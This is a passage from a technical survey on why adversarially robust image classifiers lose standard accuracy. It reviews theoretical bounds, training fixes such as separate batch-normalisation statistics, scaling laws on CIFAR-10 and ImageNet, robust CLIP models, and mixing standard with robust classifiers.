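*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of this arrangement to bound the size of a robust network. The first d − 1 input numbers each take K evenly spaced values, which gives a grid of K^(d−1) points with arbitrary labels. The last number is the fragile feature. It is slightly more than ½ for positive points and slightly less for negative ones, so a flat boundary at ½ classifies every point correctly until an attacker sets the last number to exactly ½. A robust network must therefore label nearly every grid point correctly from the first d − 1 numbers alone.

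There are 2^(K^(d−1)) possible labellings. The VC dimension of a family of networks is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and it grows only polynomially with the number of weights. For some labelling, a network therefore needs a number of weights exponential in d to bring its robust error below a fixed constant.

The grid points can be well separated, so Yang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a perfectly robust classifier exists. But at CIFAR-10's dimension and measured separation, the formula gives more than 10^300 weights, ignoring an unknown constant.

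A network needs far fewer weights to be robust on a finite training set. For N training examples in d dimensions, Li and colleagues prove that roughly N × d weights are enough and that at least about √(Nd) are necessary. For CIFAR-10, these are about 150 million and 12,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. This result fits with networks reaching 100% robust accuracy on their training images and about half that on new ones. It also weakens the evidence from Yang and colleagues' networks, which were trained on the test images and so show only that a network can be robust on a finite set of images.

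Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust accuracy on new images comes from limited expressive power rather than poor algorithms. In their construction, a flat boundary gives a simple but fragile rule, while the robust rule is still an arbitrary list. One reason to doubt the conjecture is that they also prove that some well-separated classes need an exponentially large network even for ordinary classification, yet networks of practical size classify photographs well. Photographs are evidently far from the worst case for standard accuracy, and they may be far from it for robust accuracy too.

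If the images lie on a surface with only k dimensions, a network can be perfectly robust with a size exponential in roughly k instead of d. Li and colleagues cite work that compressed handwritten digits to about ten dimensions. But the theorem only covers attacks that stay on the surface. Attacks on photographs usually aren't restricted this way, and may produce images that a camera wouldn't.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives a related theorem on why ordinary training yields fragile networks. A network that minimises its training error fits simple features first and does not learn robust features that are more complex.

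### With no limit on the classifier

If the classifier can be any function, limited complexity can't cause the loss, and the remaining source is the distance between the most robust classifier and the Bayes classifier. Morris and colleagues bounded this distance in October 2026. Their bound is of order ε for a smooth Bayes boundary and order √ε for one with corners.

Morris and colleagues treat a two-class classifier as the region of inputs it labels positive, and compare regions by their Hausdorff distance inside a bounded window. This is the largest distance from any point in either region to the nearest point of the other. The proof is by contradiction. If the robust region reached too far beyond the Bayes region, cutting a suitable ball out of it would lower the robust error.

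The theorem assumes that both classes have continuous densities, that at least one density is positive at every point, and that the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. The boundary may have corners but no infinitely sharp spikes. These assumptions exclude the striped example, whose densities jump at every edge. They also exclude classes with an empty gap between them, because any boundary inside the gap would be equally accurate. Robustness should be easiest for these separated classes.

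The earlier one-dimensional example, with 80% of points around −1 and 20% around +1, satisfies the assumptions. Dobriban and colleagues' formula gives 0.693/(1 − ε) as the best robust cut-off.

| Budget ε | Best robust cut-off | Distance from the Bayes cut-off | Added standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.700 | 0.007 | 0.0004 points |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.077 | 0.04 points |
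| 0.5 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 2.5 points |

For small budgets ε, the cut-off moves by about 0.7ε. The standard error is flat around its minimum, so the added error grows with the square of this distance. García Trillos and Murray (2020) had already proved in *Adversarial Classification* that, in one dimension, under mild assumptions and for small ε, one can reach the best robust classifier by starting from the Bayes classifier and following an equation for the moving boundary.

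Corners are worse because shortening the boundary tends to reduce robust error. Inputs within about ε of the boundary, on either side, are vulnerable to attack. If the positive region is a wedge, cutting its tip back by a distance r shortens the boundary in proportion to r, which reduces robust error by order εr. The cut also mislabels an area of order r², where the densities differ by order r, so it adds error of order r³. The reduction and the added error balance when r is of order √ε.

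Two decision boundaries can be close together and still give very different accuracies. When a classifier averages the ten thousand weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, raising its cut-off from 0 to 0.06 shifts the boundary by only 0.06 in the ℓ∞ norm. But standard accuracy drops from 99.87% to about 50%, because nearly all the positive examples lie between the two boundaries.

The bound may also be too loose to be useful for images. For a smooth boundary, the distance is at most a constant times dε. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, dε is about 96, but no two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The bound is therefore useful only if the constant is below about 0.01.

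With finite data, the theorem for smooth boundaries needs roughly ε^(−2d) examples. That is about a million for three dimensions and a budget of 0.1, but around 10^9,200 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With corners the exponent is −1.5d, which is hardly more practical. (ChatGPT 5.6 supplied the first proof of a lemma that extends this result to norms such as ℓ∞.)

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, but Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers when they contrast their own theorem with earlier results about restricted classifiers. That description does fit Nakkiran's bound. The Morris and Tsipras theorems are compatible because the first describes what happens on a fixed distribution as the perturbation budget shrinks, while the second uses a budget large enough to reverse the weak features.

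### Separate statistics for clean and perturbed images

There is more direct evidence that details of training reduce accuracy. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's internal values using their mean and variance over the current batch of training images. At test time, the network uses averages of these statistics saved during training. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that clean and perturbed images produce different internal values, so that statistics computed on a mixture suit neither.

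The AdvProp method trains a network on clean and adversarial images, with separate normalisation layers for each and all other weights shared. The finished network keeps only the normalisation layers for clean images. The standard accuracies below are for ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255 during training.

| Network | Clean images only | Both kinds, shared statistics | Both kinds, separate statistics |
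| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Separate statistics turn a loss of 2 to 3 points into a small gain for the two ResNets. They make almost no difference for EfficientNet-B7, which gains from perturbed images with or without them. Xie and colleagues suggest that more powerful networks are better at handling clean and perturbed images together, and that weak perturbations also help. The accuracy of EfficientNet-B8, an even larger network, rose from 84.8% to 85.5%.

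So training on adversarial examples does not have to lower standard accuracy. But Xie and colleagues aimed to improve standard accuracy and say they did not focus on defence. A network that normalises every input as if it were clean may have little robustness, as a later experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests.

### Conflicting gradients and mixed statistics

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, tried separate statistics in networks meant to be robust. They started with a loss that combines the classification losses on the clean and perturbed images with a penalty on the distance between the network's internal features for the two images. TRADES has a similar penalty on predictions. Waseda et al. identify two problems with the loss they started with.

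One problem is that the gradient of the penalty can conflict with the gradient of the classification losses. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the perturbed image's features towards the clean image's, but it can also move the clean image's features towards the perturbed image's, which spoils features that the network needs for classification. The two gradients opposed each other for over 40% of the network's parameters. Waseda and colleagues therefore treat the clean features as a fixed target, so that only the perturbed image's features move.

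The other is that normalisation layers mix the statistics of clean and perturbed images, which they fix by using separate layers for each during training. At test time they use the layers for perturbed images on every input, whereas AdvProp uses the layers for clean images. The table gives standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Change to the loss or network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
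| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.93% / 46.50% | 86.25% / 41.17% |
| Fixed target | 82.47% / 45.21% | 86.60% / 42.04% |
| Separate statistics | 84.35% / 47.96% | 87.13% / 47.31% |
| Both | 85.51% / 49.30% | 88.27% / 47.98% |

The evidence that mixed statistics cause the loss is much stronger than the evidence that conflicting gradients do. On ResNet-18, a fixed target reduced the conflict between the two gradients, raising their cosine similarity from 0.06 to 0.68, but both accuracies fell. On the larger network, separate statistics raised robust accuracy by 6 points without reducing the conflict. Waseda and colleagues explain that a fixed target also weakens the penalty, so it helps reliably only once the statistics are separate.

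Their full method adds other parts, including a small network that predicts the clean features from the perturbed ones. With ResNet-18 it reaches 87.82% standard and 49.02% robust accuracy, against 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES in the same experiments. With WideResNet-34-10 it reaches 90.89% and 50.77%, against 84.33% and 51.75% for TRADES. Averaging the larger network's weights over training changes its figures to 90.06% and 54.03%, but this makes the comparison less even because the TRADES network's weights were not averaged.

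In another test, switching the finished ResNet-18 to its normalisation layers for clean images, with all other weights unchanged, raised standard accuracy from 87.93% to 92.84%. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. The choice of normalisation statistics can therefore remove nearly all of a network's robustness, and neither setting gave both high standard accuracy and robustness. The method depends on batch normalisation, so it may not carry over directly to transformers, which normalise differently.

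### Too much pressure on difficult images

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how much a ResNet-18's output scores change when an attacker perturbs an image. After adversarial training, the scores change less on images where the attack still succeeds than on images where it fails. In an ordinary network, the reverse is true. This is evidence against the usual assumption that attacks succeed on images the network has not learned well enough.

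Wang and Liu conclude that training has suppressed the changes too far, which leaves no useful signal for moving the decision boundary away from these images. The prediction then flips abruptly after a small change in the scores. They add a penalty to make the scores change in proportion to the perturbation, so halfway to the perturbed image, the scores should have changed by half as much. They report higher standard and robust accuracy than common baselines on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

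The measurement could also arise because some images' two highest scores are already close together, so a small change is enough to flip the label. Sorting images by whether the attack succeeds could then group small changes with the successful attacks, even if training had suppressed nothing. In that case, the reported gains would support the remedy but not the explanation of why it works.

In *Robust Alignment* (April 2026), Yanyun Wang, Li Liu and three colleagues studied the CIFAR-10 training images that the network labels correctly but that an attacker can make it mislabel with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Training on these images with much weaker perturbations, or none, barely changed robust accuracy. It did change standard accuracy, which rose when the perturbation was suitably small. By contrast, weakening the perturbations on all the other images badly reduced robustness.

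This is good evidence that some of the loss in standard accuracy from adversarial training does not improve robustness. It also agrees with Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's finding that training pushes the boundary out too far in some directions. The new method uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for the fragile images and adds a penalty when the prediction for a blend of two perturbed versions of an image differs from the blend of their predictions. The researchers report gains in both standard and robust accuracy over four common baselines.

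Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the loss to images that are hard to learn, such as untypical or mislabelled ones. They consider a linear classifier that gives the correct class a probability of σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the example's distance from the boundary. Each example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(z). If an attack moves every example 1 closer to the boundary, this value rises from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy example at a distance of 5 and from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard one at a distance of 1, so hard examples gain far more influence.

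On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues followed the 10,000 hardest training images. Late in adversarial training, when the learning rate dropped, the network began to fit these images and its robust accuracy on test images began to fall. They call this memorisation. Removing hard images from training raised robust accuracy more than it raised the standard accuracy of an ordinary network. This complicates the explanation that the loss comes from too little data, because a smaller training set gave better results.

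It is difficult to know how many images to remove, so the method keeps them all and softens the labels. The harder an image is, the further the target probability for the correct class is set below 100%. The aim is to raise robust accuracy, which was 51.80% in the starting network, alongside 87.19% standard accuracy. Higher robust accuracy at the same standard accuracy would improve the trade-off, but it would not recover the standard accuracy already lost.

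### Changing fewer weights

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, look for the cause of the loss in the network's weights. They used adversarial training to adapt ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, to CIFAR-10. The 5% of parameters with the largest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Updating only about 5% of the parameters gave higher robust accuracy than updating all of them, under all four attacks they tried. Leaving the rest unchanged should also preserve more of what the network learned in pretraining.

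But accuracy and robustness depend on some of the same parameters. Setting the top 5% of parameters to zero lowered accuracy under attack from 43.60% to 3.70%, and standard accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Zeroing a random 5% lowered them only to 39.48% and 81.83%. Restricting the updates may limit the damage to standard accuracy, but the updates still change parameters that standard accuracy relies on.

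### How much accuracy better training recovers

None of these methods closes the gap to ordinary training. Waseda and colleagues made the clearest progress. Their larger network with weight averaging has 90.06% standard accuracy, against 84.33% for TRADES and about 95% for an ordinary network. That recovers just over half of the loss with no extra images and somewhat better robustness, although the attacker still succeeds on 46% of the test images. A large part of the drop therefore came from the way researchers trained these networks. The remaining 5 points could come from the images, the size of the training set or undiscovered flaws in training.

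## How much of the gap remains with more data and larger models?

The networks that recovered about half of the lost accuracy learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Other researchers have added up to 300 million images and made the networks about eight times larger, and both standard and robust accuracy have risen. That rise alone doesn't show that robust networks now give up little standard accuracy, because ordinary networks also improve with more data and parameters.

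### CIFAR-10 since 2018

The table lists leading robust networks at a budget of 8/255, with an ordinary network in the first row for comparison. All accuracies except those in the last row are from RobustBench.

| Year | Network | Parameters | Extra training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| – | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 36 million | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
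| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | Photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | Photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
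| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 366 million | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

From 2018 to 2025, standard accuracy rose by 8.6 points and robust accuracy by 30.9. The 2018 network was 7.6 points less accurate than the ordinary WideResNet in the first row, while the 2025 network is 1.0 point more accurate. But the 2025 network is still well behind the best ordinary networks. It misclassifies 424 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 50 at the highest standard accuracy Bunzel reports, 99.50%.

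Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained that network for *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into small patches, here 2 × 2 pixels, and computes how each patch relates to all the others, whereas a WideResNet slides small filters across the image. The researchers measured the robust accuracy of 74.97% themselves with AutoAttack, and RobustBench, which has no entries newer than 2024, does not list it. The network has none of the unusual components that tend to make AutoAttack overestimate robustness, so stronger attacks would probably not lower the figure by much. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still lists the 2024 network as the state of the art, so surveys can miss the current record.

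### Where the gains came from

Three networks on RobustBench from the 2020 paper *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* help separate the effect of data from that of model size. A WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra images had 85.29% standard accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy. Adding extra images raised these to 91.10% and 65.87%. A smaller network, with 36 million parameters instead of 267 million, reached 89.48% and 62.76% with extra images. The extra images therefore added 5.8 points of standard accuracy, and the larger network added 1.6.

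Later networks were mostly trained on synthetic images from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then generate new ones from pure noise. The quality of these images seems to matter more than their number. The 2021 network trained on 100 million synthetic images has 88.74% standard accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used half as many images, from a newer diffusion model, and reached 93.25% with a network of the same size. Other details of training also differed, so better images may not explain the whole gain.

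Wu, Song and colleagues varied only the mixture of images, using a smaller transformer with 85 million parameters (ViT-B/2). They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack:

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 only | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| Half CIFAR-10, half synthetic | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| One-tenth CIFAR-10, nine-tenths synthetic | 94.4% | 73.8% |
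| Synthetic only | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Synthetic images raised both accuracies by about 17 points. They came from a set that Wang, Pang and colleagues had generated with a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10. This complicates the idea that robust networks lose accuracy because there are too few photographs. The 50,000 originals evidently contain enough information for a much better classifier than adversarial training produces from them directly. A diffusion model can extract some of that information and turn it into new training images.

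*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal representations of images as a training signal. It reports gains in both standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, on top of those from synthetic images.

Synthetic images may also inflate robustness scores because they closely resemble the test images, a possibility that *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) investigates. Some resemblance is unavoidable, since a good generator should produce images like those in the test set. But a network that benefits from this resemblance may do less well on new photographs of the same ten classes.

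With this much data, TRADES also behaves differently. Its weight β sets how strongly training penalises unstable predictions. In the original experiments with a ResNet-18, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by 3.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.4. Wu, Song and colleagues repeated such a sweep with ViT-B/2 and 50 million synthetic images, this time testing with AutoAttack:

| β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
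| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Lowering the penalty weight β from 6 to 2 raised standard accuracy by 2.1 points, and robust accuracy, if anything, rose slightly, so a stronger penalty had no benefit in this range. The trade-off must return at some smaller β, because β = 0 is ordinary training and gives almost no robustness. But large robust networks lost some standard accuracy unnecessarily because researchers had kept a setting that suited WideResNets.

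### The 2024 scaling laws

How far could more data and larger networks take this? Bartoldson and colleagues tried to answer this by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and training data. They varied three things:

- the network, using eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters;
- the number of synthetic training images, from 5 million to 100 million;
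- the quality of those images, using seven sets from three kinds of generator.

They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images after a standard vision network has processed them. A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give an FID of zero. The seven sets had FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65. With rare exceptions, each network was trained on each image only once, so a larger dataset meant new images.

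If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images, the main formula for the loss is

L = A/N^p + B(1 + FID)^r / D^q + E(1 + FID)^s.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. Neither change affects the third term, but better images can lower it. Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted A, B, E, p and q to 40 training runs on the best images. They then kept those values fixed and chose r and s to match runs on three other sets of images. The formula then predicted the losses on two sets that they had not used for fitting.

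The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size (N) and dataset size (D). Training one of these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with 6 × N × D for an ordinary language model, where D counts words or word fragments. The multiplier is larger because a WideResNet applies each weight at many positions in the image, and because the attack at each training step makes the step take about nine times as much computation. The loss is lowest when network size is proportional to computation to the power 0.48 and dataset size to computation to the power 0.52, so the two should grow at nearly the same rate.

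By this standard, the leading 2023 network was too large for the number of images it processed in training. With about the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, compared with the 2023 network's 267 million. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, 0.9 points higher than the 2023 network's, and its standard accuracy was 93.11%, 0.1 points lower. Their most robust network, the 2024 entry in the first table, processed 500 million training examples, counting repeats, and took over 10²¹ operations to train.

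### The ceiling near 90%

With unlimited parameters and unlimited images of perfect quality, the formula gives a loss of 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues convert this into a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to their estimate for people labelling attacked images. They estimate that even with perfect images, reaching human-level robust accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading AI chips.

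If the network and dataset grow from their 2024 sizes in the recommended proportions, then at 10³⁰ operations the network would have about 6 trillion parameters and train on about 20 trillion images. The task is only to sort tiny pictures into ten classes, so scaling up the 2024 method is not a practical way to close the gap.

The ceiling is much less certain than the rising need for computation. The largest runs behind the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate for human level extrapolates by a factor of 4 billion. The ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a power law with no floor to the lowest loss at each level of computation. For one set of good images, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, whereas the formula with a floor puts the minimum possible loss on those images at 0.56. The fitted floor is above zero even though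 the fit allowed zero, which is some evidence for a limit, but the runs are too small to show where it lies.

The loss, TRADES with β = 5, is also an indirect measure of errors because it combines standard and robust performance. Training used label smoothing, so the target probability for the correct class was about 91% instead of 100%. A network that met this target on every image would make no mistakes but still have an ordinary loss of about 0.1. Some of the floor may therefore not come from images that are impossible to classify.

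The law's main limitation is that it describes only WideResNets trained in one way. Wu, Song and colleagues' largest transformer exceeded the 2024 network's robust accuracy by 1.3 points and its standard accuracy by 2.1. The transformer had fewer parameters and was trained on a sixth as many distinct synthetic images, which were of slightly lower quality. Both models were trained on 500 million examples in total. A different architecture can therefore do better than the law predicts, and the 90% ceiling does not apply to every classifier.

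Gains in proven robustness are also slow. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that generated images raise certified accuracy by up to 8 points in some cases, but expresses doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

### ImageNet with a billion images

Robust training on ImageNet is expensive, so for years it used smaller networks and less data than ordinary training did. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced this cost with a two-stage method called AdvXL:

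1. Train for a long time on shrunken images, typically 112 × 112 pixels, with a weak attack of one or two steps.
2. Train briefly on full-size images of 224 × 224 pixels, with a three-step attack.

Shrinking the images cuts the computation by 75%. In a test with a small transformer, it lowered standard accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Most of the extra images came from the web with captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption.

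The savings allowed a larger network, a larger dataset and longer training. The networks below are vision transformers, labelled B, L and H from smallest to largest. The budget is 4/255, and the attack is 20 steps of PGD.

| Network | Images in addition to ImageNet | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 74.8% | 54.7% |
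| ViT-H/14 | None | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | About 13 million, same length of training | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | About 13 million, longer training | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | About 13 million, longer training | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 400 million, longer training | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 1.3 billion, longer training | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With the same network and length of training, adding 13 million images raised standard accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4 points, so the gain came from the variety of the images alone. A larger network helped much more when there were more images. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points with ImageNet alone, but by 2.2 points with the larger dataset.

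The largest AdvXL network, with about a billion parameters, has 83.9% standard accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best earlier network that the paper lists had 78.9% and 59.6%. AdvXL used about 12 times as much computation. Its last increase in size, from ViT-H to ViT-g, raised robust accuracy from 69.8% to 71.0% and left standard accuracy unchanged.

In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet using synthetic images and larger networks. Their lead over AdvXL is within the margin of error, since AdvXL's figure comes from a test on 5,000 images. They also found that the training loss could start to oscillate and lead to overfitting, and developed ways to reduce this.

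By Bunzel's figures, the best ordinary network on ImageNet has 91.0% standard accuracy, 7.1 points more than AdvXL. The two networks also differ in design and training data, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of robustness on accuracy.

### Size without robust training

If ordinary training made very large networks robust, we would not need adversarial training, which reduces accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by comparing 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests included random noise, geometric patterns laid over the picture, inserted objects and changes of artistic style.

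The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. On average, it fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The formula for data predicts a success rate of about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest. But larger models also tended to have more training data, so this formula attributes some of the effect of model size to data. The quality of the data mattered too. One of the DINOv2 models, trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest success rate, at 10.3%.

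These changes have no size limit, and many are easy to see. The attacker also doesn't use the model's gradients to find its weaknesses. The results therefore show that ordinary models handle unusual pictures better as they grow, but not that they resist attacks within 4/255 or 8/255. OpenAI's CLIP, an ordinary model trained on 400 million captioned images, gets 0% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks within 4/255.

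### Does ΔCLIP have "little-to-no cost"?

CLIP learns to represent images and captions as lists of numbers, with each image close to its own caption. It can then classify an image without further training by choosing the class name closest to it, which is called zero-shot classification. Training CLIP takes a lot of compute, so earlier researchers made it robust by briefly training the finished model on attacked ImageNet images. TeCoA uses class names in this training, while FARE needs no labels and trains the model to keep its image features stable under attack.

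In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead used attacks throughout the training of the image network. Their model, ΔCLIP, saw about 5.8 billion training samples from DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion captioned web images. Most of the training again used shrunken images and weak attacks. They trained the text network without attacks and kept its weights fixed while training the image network.

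The table gives zero-shot results on ImageNet and the averages over all 15 datasets for which the paper reports robustness. The perturbation budget is 4/255, and the TeCoA and FARE models shown were trained with the same budget.

| Model | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust | 15 datasets, standard | 15 datasets, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 73.4% | 0% |
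| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 50.5% | 25.0% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.4% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 71.2% | 54.6% |

ImageNet results alone understate how much standard accuracy TeCoA loses. TeCoA seems to lose as little as ΔCLIP on ImageNet, but on photographs of cars its standard accuracy is 37.8%, against 79.4% for OpenAI's CLIP and 91.7% for ΔCLIP. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that brief robust training makes a model overfit to ImageNet, which would explain why accuracy falls mainly on other datasets.

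ΔCLIP does poorly on satellite images (EuroSAT), where its standard accuracy is 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for OpenAI's CLIP, and its robust accuracy is only 5.0%. The robust accuracy figures are somewhat uncertain, because they come from 1,000 images per dataset and two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Sampling error alone could shift the ImageNet figure by about 3 points, but ΔCLIP's lead over TeCoA and FARE is far larger than that on most datasets.

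Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that their models gain robustness at "little-to-no cost in clean data performance". Compared with OpenAI's CLIP, that is nearly true on average. But the image network in their ΔCLIP is about twice as large as CLIP's and was trained on a much larger collection of images, advantages that would also have helped an ordinary model.

A closer comparison is CLIPA-v2, an ordinary model that Xianhang Li, Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie described in 2023. It uses the same ViT-H/14 image network and DataComp-1B collection as ΔCLIP, and its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 81.1%. ΔCLIP's accuracy is 6.3 points lower, which means it makes about a third more mistakes.

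This comparison isn't exact either. CLIPA-v2 was trained on about 13 billion samples, more than twice as many as ΔCLIP, so some of the 6.3-point gap may come from ΔCLIP's shorter training. ΔCLIP was also trained on machine-written captions and with an additional captioning task, both of which could have affected its accuracy. An exact test would require training the same model with and without attacks, keeping everything else the same. Until someone does that, a loss of several points on ImageNet is a better estimate than "little-to-no" loss.

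### The cost at equal size and data

Bunzel's comparisons on RobustBench also pair robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture. For the 41 CIFAR-10 networks with an exact match, robust training lowers standard accuracy by 7.9 points on average, and by between 2.2 and 15.8 points for individual networks. On ImageNet, the average loss over 30 networks is 8.5 points. One robust ImageNet network has 0.4 points higher standard accuracy than its ordinary counterpart, but the ordinary networks used their original training recipes, even where a newer recipe gives higher accuracy. Some robust networks also had extra training data that the ordinary ones lacked. Both differences favour the robust networks, so the true loss may be larger.

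On CIFAR-100, the measured accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks depends heavily on which ordinary network is used for comparison. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a robust ViT-L/2 with 82.45% standard and 44.07% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is higher than the 80.75% of Bunzel's ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but it has over eight times as many parameters and was trained with 50 million synthetic images. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison has 96.08% standard accuracy.

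Experiments that change only the strength of robust training avoid this problem. Wang, Li and colleagues varied the number of attack steps in AdvXL's second stage, using the same ViT-B/16 and only ImageNet's own images. Going from one step to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered standard accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%, even though larger networks and datasets had improved both.

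The same thing happened when Wang, Xie and colleagues connected ΔCLIP to a language model that answers questions about pictures. They compared ordinary training for this task with training against attacks of two strengths, always starting from the same ΔCLIP image network:

| Attack during question-answering training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 4/255 | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 |
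| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Training at 4/255 offers a good tradeoff, lowering standard accuracy by 1.0 point while raising accuracy under attack at that budget by 5.3 points. The tradeoff is worse at 8/255. Compared with ordinary training, training at 8/255 raises accuracy under an 8/255 attack by 11.3 points but lowers standard accuracy by 5.3 points. The resulting model is also less accurate under a 4/255 attack than the model trained at 4/255.

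## Can a standard and a robust classifier be combined to recover accuracy?

Researchers can combine the predictions of an ordinary network and a robust one instead of training one network to be both accurate and robust. The combination is still a single function from images to labels, so any theorem about all classifiers, such as the one by Tsipras and colleagues, also applies to it. If it balances accuracy and robustness better than existing robust networks, those networks had not reached the best possible balance. Accuracy and robustness might still conflict once that balance is reached.

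### Adding two sets of probabilities

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, take a weighted average of the probabilities that the two networks give to each class. If the standard network gives class i a probability of g_i(x) and the robust network gives it h_i(x), the mixture gives it

(1 − α) g_i(x) + α h_i(x),

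and predicts the class with the highest total. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Neither network needs retraining, and changing α shifts the balance between accuracy and robustness.

An attacker can make the standard network almost certain of a wrong class. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so the wrong class can lead the right one by at most 1 in the standard network, which adds at most 1 − α to its lead in the mixture. Suppose the robust network is right, and its probability for the right class is higher than for any other class by at least m under every allowed perturbation. This margin contributes αm. The mixture is therefore right under every allowed perturbation if αm > 1 − α, which means

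m > (1 − α)/α.

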